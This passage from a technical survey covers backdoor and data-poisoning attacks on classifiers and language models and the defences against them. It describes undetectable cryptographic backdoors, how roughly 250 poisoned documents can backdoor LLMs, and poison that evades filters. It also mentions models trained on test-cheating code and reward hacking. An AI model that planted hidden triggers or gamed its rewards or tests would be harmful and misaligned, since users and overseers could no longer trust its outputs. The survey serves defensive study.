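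Examples of triggered inputs would help much more. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who uses a complicated or secret rule to decide which inputs count as triggered. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned samples, the model must learn the rule from those samples during training. A defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can use the same training procedure to produce a detector for triggered inputs. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

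A good filter could supply many of these examples, but a developer without one may have none. Kaneko's proof also does not cover poisoned images optimised for the attack, which many clean-label attacks use.

### Poison with correct labels

Manoj and Blum's filter depends on the poison having false labels. In the two-dimensional example, a clean-label attacker would add the trigger to the positive sample and submit $(1, 3)$ with its correct, positive label. The backdoored rule $\text{sign}(x_1 + x_2)$ still fits all the data. A learner who minimises the robust loss over all shifts in $x_2$ again chooses $\text{sign}(x_1)$, but this rule classifies every training sample correctly. Its robust loss is zero, so the filter from Theorem 18 stops at step 1 and returns the poison with the rest of the data.

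Robust learning still works in this case, and the same argument applies whenever all the labels are correct and no allowed patch changes a true label. The true rule then has zero robust loss on the entire dataset, so the learner can find a rule with zero robust loss. With enough clean samples, that rule will also resist the trigger on new inputs. The theorem's definition counts the unchanged dataset as successfully filtered. In the everyday sense of filtering, though, the two problems are different here, because the learner defeats the attack without any information about which samples are poisoned.

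Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their combined training lowered the success rate of a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 0.2% without identifying any poisoned samples. The checkerboard attack that defeated training with 12-step changes also used correct labels, so clean-label poison is harmless to a robust learner only if it has a suitable set of patches.

Correctly labelled poison is harder to defend against when the attacker isn't restricted to a limited set of patches. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) let the attacker add any correctly labelled samples to cause an error on one chosen input. They measure the share of inputs on which such an attack can succeed. This share can be large even for some learners that need close to the fewest possible samples without an attack, such as support vector machines,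 which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. If the attacker can add at most $t$ samples, the amount of data that the best robust learner needs grows almost in proportion to $t$. The defence depends on the choice of learning algorithm, since the data contain no false labels to find.

*Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) describes an attacker who removes a tiny share of the training samples and later makes small changes to the inputs the model receives. For some tasks that are learnable without an attack, this combination makes the model wrong on almost every input. A filter can't help because the attacker adds no poisoned samples for it to discard. Manoj and Blum's theorems don't cover this attack because they assume that the clean samples are a fair random selection.

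### Deep networks and single samples

The proofs require enough clean data for a rule's robust loss on the training set to match its robust loss on new inputs. The amount required grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs a family of rules can label in every possible way. For large neural networks, this can be more than any realistic dataset contains, and Manoj and Blum note that such arguments don't explain why these networks do well on new data. They leave open how far adversarial training can detect backdoors in deep learning. Their MNIST trial and Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that robust training can work in deep networks when the simulated changes suit the trigger, but neither tests whether robust training and filtering remain equivalent in these networks.

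Later work has also reduced the amount of poison proven to be enough for an attack. Manoj and Blum's guarantee for the attacker requires a number of poisoned samples on the order of the VC dimension divided by the allowed failure rate. For linear rules in 1,000 dimensions and a 5% failure rate, that is about 20,000, up to a constant factor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single sample can be enough. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data, but does need to know its size, a limit on how large the inputs are and some details of the training. The proof requires a sample whose magnitude grows with the size of the training set, although much smaller ones worked in experiments. Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether a filter would detect such a sample.

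One sample among 50,000 can change the robust loss by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the filter from Theorem 18 would probably leave it in the data for robust training to counteract. A developer who planned to retrain normally would need a filter that finds that one sample.

The robust loss is stable because it counts errors, and one sample can add only one error. Practical training usually minimises a smoother loss, in which a single extreme sample can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) addresses a similar problem in methods that fit polynomials to data, where one corrupted sample can make even a good polynomial appear to have an arbitrarily large error. Its algorithm removes outliers before fitting a polynomial, so the robust learner contains a filter by design. It aims for accuracy on ordinary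 inputs rather than resistance to triggers.

*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) describes a learner for linear rules that keeps every sample but gives suspicious ones less weight in the loss. It also suggests deleting outliers as a promising alternative to reweighting. The two methods are closely related, since deleting a sample is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

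## After deployment, is correcting an attack harder than detecting it?

Manoj and Blum's equivalence between filtering and robust learning applies while the developer still has the training data. Someone who buys a finished model has only the model and the inputs that arrive later. If an input image shows a stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it, the system can reject the image or try to give its true label, "stop". Rejecting it seems easier, because the system only has to detect that something is wrong.

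### Rejecting a triggered input

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used the trigger's main strength to detect it. A good trigger works on any picture, so it usually still works after someone blends a second picture into the first. For each new input, the method has three steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the input and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Run the model on all the blends.
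3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions, and reject the input if it is below a threshold.

An ordinary stop sign blended with other signs confuses the model, so its predictions are uncertain and tend to change from blend to blend. If the stop sign carries the trigger, the model confidently gives nearly every blend the attacker's label. The entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

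where $M$ is the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$ for blend $n$. $H$ is 0 if the model is certain about every blend, and 1 if it always divides its probability evenly between two classes. Strictly, $H$ measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether the label changes between blends. A model that confidently gave every blend a different label would also score 0.

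The defender has no triggered inputs with which to set the detection threshold, so Gao and colleagues set it from clean images, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below. In tests with 2,000 triggered images each, none got past the detector on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, even when the threshold was set to reject only 0.5% of clean images. On MNIST, with a nine-pixel trigger, 1.85% got through at the 1% setting, although the paper's text reports rates below 1% for all results at that setting. The method also detected a trigger consisting of a faint cartoon cat that covered the whole image. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that otherwise took 4.6 milliseconds.

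As with filters, most of what the detector rejects may be clean. If a fleet of cars reads a million signs, 100 of which carry the trigger, a 1% false rejection rate leaves about 10,000 clean signs without a label.

The method depends on a trigger that works on every class. In one test, the trigger made the model label pictures from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes "horse" 98% of the time, but worked on only 12% to 20% of ships and trucks. Gao and colleagues accept that their detector seems ineffective against triggers that work on only some classes, unless the defender has examples of triggered inputs. An attacker who controls the model can also train it to produce similar entropy for clean and triggered inputs. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that does this and still succeeds 95% of the time. In a very small test in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible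 Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the detector missed all 20 triggered images.

Even a working detector gives little help with correction. If every blend of the doctored stop sign gets the label "speed limit", the predictions reveal the trigger but contain no information about the sign's correct label. Randomised smoothing, a common way to correct altered inputs, takes a vote over the model's labels for many slightly altered copies. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this fails against a backdoor if the attacker has made the model mislabel all the copies too.

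Correction also gets harder as the number of classes grows. With only two classes, a defender who knows that a label is wrong also knows the right one, but with the 43 classes of GTSRB, 42 remain possible. A detector that looks for triggers doesn't even establish that the label is wrong. For example, a real speed-limit sign with a Post-it on it carries the trigger, but the model still labels it correctly.

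### From a detector to a classifier

Correction and detection are closer in difficulty for a different attack, adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to fool a model. The model and its training data may be sound. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector of such inputs can be used to build a classifier that labels them correctly.

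Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs, and let $\epsilon$ be the furthest that the attacker can move one. A detector gives each input a label or rejects it. It is robust on a clean input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and gives every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ either the same label or a rejection. A detector that rejects everything fails this test, because it doesn't label $x$. Tramèr's classifier handles a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

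1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for an input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that it doesn't reject, and return the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector labels it. The search may find some other $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

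$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust at that distance, so it must either reject $x'$ or give it the true label of $x$. It didn't reject $x'$, so the label is right.

Suppose inputs are points on a line, with every clean stop sign at 0 and every clean speed-limit sign at 10. A detector labels points up to 1 "stop" and points from 9 up "speed limit", and rejects those in between. It is robust at a distance of 8, because moving a stop sign that far leads to a rejection at worst. For a sign at 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds only the label "stop", and returns it. For a sign at 5, it searches from 1 to 9 and finds both labels. The classifier can therefore correct shifts of up to 4, half the distance at which the detector works.

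Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats every bit three times, transmitting 000 or 111, the receiver can detect two errors but correct only one. If noise flips one bit of 000, the receiver might see 010 and can restore 000. If noise flips two bits, the receiver might see 110, which is clearly an error but is closer to 111.

The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector runs the classifier on an input $\hat{x}$ and searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an input that gets a different label. It rejects $\hat{x}$ if one exists and otherwise returns the classifier's label. Suppose the detector returned a wrong label for some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including the point halfway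 between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. That point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier wouldn't be robust on $x$.

Building a detector from a classifier loses some clean accuracy, unlike building a classifier from a detector. The new detector rejects an unaltered image whenever the classifier labels some nearby image differently, so its clean accuracy only equals the classifier's robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier Tramèr lists had a robust accuracy of about 79% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255. A detector built from it would withstand changes of up to 8 steps but would reject or mislabel about 21% of unaltered images.

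Neither construction needs more training data, but both need a search over every image within a certain distance. That search is intractable for a neural network, so the constructions are mainly useful for checking claims. If a detector's published results imply a far more robust classifier than anyone has built, either the detector is a breakthrough or its results are wrong. The implied classifier might owe its robustness to unlimited computation, but Tramèr replies that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation, since adversarial training already fits its altered training images perfectly.

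Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, missed up to 19% of attacks and wrongly rejected up to 20% of clean images, leaving a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier reached 10% at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed, though sometimes only slightly better. Another CIFAR-10 detector implied a robust accuracy of 75% where the best classifier reached 30%, but one ImageNet detector implied 7% where the best reached 5%. Researchers had tested most of the detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

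Certified results can't be wrong in this way, and they fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector for changes of 8 steps had a robust accuracy of 37%, while a certified classifier for changes of 4 steps had 39%. Correcting an adversarial example therefore seems about twice as hard as detecting it, measured by the size of the change.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover a Post-it

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and patch size doesn't. For example, suppose a plain picture of 32 by 32 pixels has two copies, one with a small square in the top left corner and the other with a small square in the bottom right. Each copy differs from the plain picture by one small patch. But a single patch that turned one copy into the other would have to cover the whole picture, so the distance between the copies is far more than the sum of their distances from the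 plain picture.

A defender could instead use an ordinary distance, such as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning nine black pixels white gives a distance of 3. The detector would then have to handle every change of that size, including faint changes spread over the whole image, and not just small squares. For a large trigger, the distance may be so great that an attacker could turn one class into another. One detector that Tramèr checked was claimed to be robust on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. No detector can be reliable at that distance, and the theorem implies nothing about correction without a reliable detector.

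STRIP detects a particular effect of the trigger on a backdoored model, and isn't guaranteed to handle every change within a given distance. Its success against a Post-it trigger therefore doesn't imply that anyone could build a classifier that labels the sign correctly despite the Post-it.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest supplier can do more than someone who contributes training data, because the supplier can write the backdoor into the model directly. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, provided that standard cryptography is secure. The model checks each input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if the input contains one. Anyone can check a signature, but producing one requires a secret key, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding an input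 that activates the backdoor. In another of their constructions, even reading the model's weights doesn't help the tester find the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The supplier could sell people a way to get fraudulent returns approved by making tiny changes to their address, such as writing "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street". The authority would see a model with good accuracy and no sign of tampering.

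An attacker who can only poison labels can't hide a trigger this well, as Kaneko's proof shows.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the defender picks a random number $u$ and computes

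$$C(x, +, y) = P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The two uses of $u$ cancel. Let $n$ be 1,000, and suppose $P$ gives a wrong answer for $370 + 450$. With $u = 800$, the defender uses $P$ to compute $370 + 800$, which is 170 modulo 1,000, and $450 - 800$, which is 650. A third call adds these to get 820, the right answer, although the defender never called $P$ on $370 + 450$. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so the defender repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the chance that the right answer is not in the majority is about 1%.

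This works because the errors are scattered at random. An attacker could instead corrupt every sum whose answer is 820. That is only one sum in a thousand, but the last call always adds two numbers that total 820, so it would fail every time. A defence against backdoors has to work even if the attacker chooses where the errors are.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this when the true label is a number that depends almost linearly on the input. They assume that inputs are spread evenly over an $n$-dimensional convex region and that the suspect model is accurate on most of them. For an input $x^*$, the defender draws a random line through it and picks two other points on the line, chosen so that each on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The attacker has corrupted only a small share of the region, so the model probably answers correctly at both points. The defender extends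 the straight line through the two answers back to $x^*$, repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The defender never uses the model's own answer for $x^*$, which the backdoor may have corrupted.

Extrapolating to $x^*$ magnifies the model's errors. Suppose the two points lie 8 and 10 units from $x^*$ and their correct values are 26 and 30. The line through them gives 10 at $x^*$. If the model predicts 26.1 and 29.9 instead, the line gives 10.9, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.9. In $n$ dimensions, errors can grow by a factor of about $n$. With 100 dimensions, the theorem guarantees an answer within 1 of the correct one only if the model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs. However, the number of queries to the model doesn't depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas learning the linear rule from scratch takes a number of samples that grows with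 $n$. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the defender can use a few labelled samples to estimate and subtract the attacker's bias, and errors then grow more slowly.

The method extends to labels that follow a polynomial of degree $d$. The defender takes $d+1$ points on the line and fits a polynomial through the model's outputs at those points. Ignoring constants, errors now grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. For $n = 100$ dimensions and $d = 2$, that factor is 160,000, and few real models are precise enough to tolerate it.

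For inputs made up of $n$ values that are each $+1$ or $-1$, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model, instead of one answer at a time, if the true function is Fourier-heavy. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the input values, and it is Fourier-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least some size $\tau$. Shallow decision trees are one example. If $\tau$ is 0.3 and the suspect model is close enough to the true function, each of its weights is within 0.1 of the true one. Products with nonzero weight in the true function then have a weight of size at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and the others have at most 0.1. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds the products with large weights by querying the suspect model, and the defender estimates their weights afresh from labelled samples. The new model takes only the list of products from the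 old one, and every sufficiently accurate model yields the same list, so the attacker cannot pass on a backdoor.

All these methods need structure in the true labels. If each label were a coin flip, knowing some labels would reveal nothing about the others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying the suspect model is then no better than collecting about as many labelled samples, so the defender might as well train a new model. Nobody has shown that the rule separating stop signs from speed-limit signs has the kind of structure these proofs need. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

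The guarantee is also weaker than a promise of the true label, because it compares the defender's answer with a canonical one, given by a clean model that doesn't depend on the suspect model. If the clean model would misclassify an honest tax return, the repaired model may too. Certified voting has a similar limit, since it guarantees only the label that an ensemble trained on clean data would have given. For linear and polynomial labels, the answer only has to be within a set margin of the canonical one, and with the basic linear method the attacker may still control where in that margin it falls.

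These proofs concern tampered models, but they do not depend on how the backdoor got there, so they also apply when poisoned training data caused it. However, the methods that use labelled samples need clean ones, which a developer may not have if its data collection is compromised.

### When detecting means knowing the right answer

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, also studies tampered models, but its defender has to detect the triggered input. The attacker begins with an honest model $f$ that labels every input 0 or 1. The attacker then receives a random input $x^*$ and builds a second model $f^*$ that gives $x^*$ the opposite label and differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to decide which pair it received.

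With two labels, detecting a triggered input is equivalent to predicting the honest model's answer, because the game counts an input as triggered only if its label has changed. A defender who detects the tampering can switch the label to recover that answer, and one who can predict that answer can detect the tampering by comparing that answer with the suspect model's.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win by learning from the suspect model. The defender has it label a small random sample, trains a new model on those labels, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the new models on the input. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has at most a 20% chance of including any input on which the two models differ, so most of the new models are trained only on labels that the tampering did not change. The vote resembles the one in DPA, except that the labels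 come from the suspect model. The chance of failure is on the order of $\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension of the family of models. For a VC dimension of 10, the proof limits this chance to about 1.5%. For a large neural network, the VC dimension may be so high that the limit is useless.

The result changes when the defender's computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can win this game if the model can be any program of reasonable size. The attacker can scramble the program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently find the special case inside it. But for small decision trees and evenly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check how many questions the tree asks before it answers. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit behind many questions. After 30 yes-or-no questions, only about one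 input in a billion remains, so an input that gets that far is suspicious. This check is faster than learning the tree.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they give the attacker different powers.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Outside the attacker's control, and may be noisy | Chosen by the attacker from a known family of rules |
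| Input to defend | Chosen by the attacker | Drawn at random |
| Access to the suspect model | Questions and answers only | Full description |
| Correctly labelled samples | Needed by some methods | None |
| Goal | A canonical answer that is accurate on average | The honest model's exact answer |

The random draw is a poor model of an attack that uses a Post-it, since a random photograph of traffic almost never includes one. But without the random draw, an attacker could start with a model that gives an unusual answer on one input and move that answer to another input, and the defender couldn't tell which of the two models was the original.

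### When there is more than one right answer

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) replaces the dishonest supplier with an honest trainer, who publishes a model. The attacker studies the model and can submit any inputs, with no limit on distance. A defender using detection must raise a flag if the model's answers are wrong. A defender using mitigation gives new answers and must either get them right or raise a flag. Neither defender may flag ordinary inputs often.

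The paper's first version, from April 2025, proves that for classification, a detection defence exists exactly when a mitigation defence does. A detector can be turned into a mitigator that returns the published model's answers together with the detector's flag. A mitigator can be turned into a detector that compares the mitigator's answers with the published model's and raises a flag if they differ too much. This works because each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is right and the model disagrees, the model must be wrong. Unlike Tramèr's constructions, these conversions are efficient.

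Gluch and Goldwasser's mitigators are efficient partly because they can refuse to label an altered input, whereas Tramèr's classifier has to label every one. A mitigator made from a detector corrects no answers, so the equivalence between detection and mitigation gives no way to turn STRIP into a system that correctly reads a sign with a Post-it on it. Gluch and Goldwasser also note that the equivalence may not hold if the trainer is dishonest, so it doesn't settle the question for backdoors.

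Comparing outputs doesn't reliably detect attacks on tasks with many right answers, such as writing a summary. Two good summaries of the same article can differ in nearly every word, so a difference doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this type in which an attack can be corrected but not detected, assuming that several advanced cryptographic tools exist.

In their task, every question has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to a question at level $k$ is itself a question at level $k + \sqrt{k}$ or higher. A model trained on $K$ samples can answer questions up to about level $K$. The attacker asks an easy question, submits the answer as the next question and continues until the model fails. If $K$ is 10,000, this takes roughly 200 rounds. Encryption hides the level of many questions, so a detector can't distinguish the attacker's question from an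 ordinary one, even with far more samples than the trainer used. But a mitigator can answer the question using on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ fresh samples, about 100 here, without needing to know whether it was an attack.

Correction is therefore easier than detection in this task, the reverse of what STRIP suggests. But the task is artificial, and the mitigator's advantage comes from data that the attacker's target didn't have. The theorem also holds if the trainer collects the extra samples in advance and keeps them secret.

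Gluch and Goldwasser revised the paper in October 2026 with a third author, Struss, and gave it a new title. They now measure computation instead of samples, and focus mainly on whether a defender gains by computing after seeing the input, rather than on detection versus mitigation. For classification, they prove that every learnable task has either a fixed defence or an attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders, provided that the stronger side has about the square of the other's resources. For generation, they construct a task that has neither at a similar gap in resources, but a defender can answer correctly by doing more computation after the question arrives, about the square root of the amount used in training. If training took a trillion steps, that would be around a million more, ignoring smaller factors.

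The defences in these proofs run a separate computation instead of building on the published model, so the proofs don't show that more computation on a question makes a model more robust. Experiments with real classifiers have been less encouraging. The revision cites a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others of defences that do extra computation on each input. None of these defences did better than a fixed model against attacks adapted to them.

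## Does the distinction hold for models that write text?

A triggered stop sign has one correct label, but a request for a summary has many acceptable answers. Gluch and Goldwasser used this difference to construct a task in which a defender can correct an attack without being able to detect it. The difference also makes it harder to define a correct answer to a triggered prompt.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pre-train it on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. An attacker can poison either dataset. Since a triggered prompt has no single true label, the natural standard is the response the model would have given if nobody had poisoned its data. For a triggered prompt $\tilde x$ and any response $y$, a successful defence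 achieves

$$p_{\text{defended}}(y \mid \tilde x) \approx p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid \tilde x)$$

where each side is the probability that a model gives that response, and the clean model is one trained without the poison. As with DPA's certificate, the defended model may still repeat the clean model's mistakes.

### Measuring responses that have no true label

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that accuracy is a suitable measure only for classification. They describe the attacker's goal as a function of the output, such as a score for whether the text contains an insult. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger whose responses meet that goal.

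The measured attack success rate depends heavily on how a study defines a successful attack. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, study backdoors that make a model abusive, and use another language model to judge whether each response is rude or aggressive. A defended model that answered every triggered prompt with gibberish would have an attack success rate of about zero. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, study backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and count any response without the usual words of refusal as a success for the attacker, so the same gibberish would score about 100%. Both studies check the quality of answers only on prompts without the trigger, so neither reports an equivalent of robust accuracy.

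Even an unpoisoned model can have a high attack success rate. One of Kim and Lee's backdoors makes the model refuse ordinary requests when the prompt has a certain sentence structure. A model trained on clean data also refused 33% of these prompts, possibly because rewriting the questions had garbled them. A defence that lowered the rate to 33% would therefore fully meet this standard.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to repair finished models and also measures how often prompts without the trigger produce the attacker's response. After the repair, the model's activations for triggered and untriggered prompts were indistinguishable along the directions the study examined. This is close to the standard above, as long as the trigger is a meaningless addition that a clean model would ignore.

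### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents when the training set is larger. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

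The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

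The success of a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned samples, not their share. The same was true of attacks during fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

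Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the dataset grows, an attacker can easily make up for a filter that catches a fixed share of them. Suppose the largest model's 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents. A filter that catches 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed. But an attacker who expects this filter can add 2,500 documents, still only about 0.001% of the dataset, and 250 will get through. False positives matter less here, because discarding 260,000 clean documents would remove only 0.1% of the dataset.

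Filters that look for unusual variance also work less well when the poisoned share of the data is small. For spectral signatures, one such filter, the condition in Tran and colleagues' proof would require 250 poisoned documents among 260 million to be about 2,500 standard deviations from the clean ones.

A constant count partly helps certificates, because a budget that covers a known attack doesn't have to grow with the dataset. DPA could certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents if all 501 models agreed on it. A larger dataset should also let the defence tolerate more poison, while the attacker still needs the same number of documents. But each of the 501 models would have only about 520 million tokens to train on. By the 20-token rule, that suits a model with 26 million parameters, which is far too small to write well. The models would also have to vote on one token at a time,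 since they would rarely agree on a whole response.

### What filtering has achieved

Souly and colleagues didn't test any filters, and there is little evidence on how well filtering pre-training data works against deliberate poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites O'Brien and others (2025) and Tice and others (2026) as evidence that filtering this data can change how a model behaves. But removing a kind of content the developer has chosen in advance is easier than finding 250 documents with an unknown trigger.

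Researchers have tested filters more often on fine-tuning data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned samples, though the rest may be enough if an attack needs only a fixed number. Draganov and colleagues found that ordinary filters stop standard attacks. On a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, a filter for unusual word frequencies caught every poisoned sample and flagged no others. A language model used as a judge also caught them all, but flagged 6% of the other samples, which the researchers considered harmful anyway. On unpoisoned data, the two filters' false-positive rates were 3.6% and 7.8%.

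The study's own poison survived eleven defences that act on the data, including a filter whose instructions described exactly what to look for. The word-frequency and judge-based filters flagged less than 6% of it.

This result challenges the idea that the harm comes from identifiable samples. Khaddaj and colleagues had argued that a filter needs the right assumptions about the attack, but here the filter had an accurate description of the attack and still failed. One possible reason is that the harm can be spread thinly over many samples. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, 50,000 tosses will produce about 500 more heads than a fair coin would. That excess is over four standard deviations, enough to tell that something is wrong, but no single head is suspicious, so there are no particular heads to delete. A developer in this position could reject the whole dataset or try to counteract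 its effect during training.

Draganov and colleagues recommend adding audits of the trained model, records of where data came from and checks on the dataset as a whole. In their own audits, asking the model direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of a model whose behaviour had changed for all prompts, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. It worked much less well when the change appeared only with a trigger. The attack depended on the share of poisoned samples, not their number, so the finding by Souly and colleagues doesn't hold for every kind of poison.

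### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Some methods keep the flawed data and try to limit what the model learns from it. Two groups published one such method, inoculation prompting, in October 2025. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model on the unchanged responses and leaves the request out when people use the model.

Fine-tuning normally minimises $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. With an added instruction $c$, the loss becomes $-\log p(y \mid c, x)$. Suppose the unwanted response is a single token, and the instruction raises its probability from 1% to 50%. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The gradient with respect to the token's score (its logit) has size $1-p$, so it shrinks from 0.99 to 0.5. The model has less to learn from the sample because the instruction already makes the response much more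 likely.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Deleting the Spanish responses instead would have left nothing to train on.

Tan and colleagues also tested the method on deliberate poison. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 samples of secure code without it. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present. An instruction saying that the assistant behaves unusually only when the prompt contains an unusual token made the trigger much less effective. The developer didn't need to know the trigger or which samples contained it. But instructions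 that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the developer has to guess what kind of trigger to describe. Half the dataset was poisoned, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a few hundred poisoned samples among millions.

The second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested only undesirable data in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, every training sample solved a programming problem by cheating on the test case. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model produced more correct solutions than it had before training. Instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But changing a single word, from "behave" to "respond", made one instruction far less effective. On clean data, the method did not significantly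 reduce performance on the tasks, although it made one model worse at following instructions.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and others that inoculation prompting reduced broad misalignment by 75–90% in a company's reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. The misalignment came from the model learning to exploit flaws in its rewards, not from an attacker.

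### Steering the model during training

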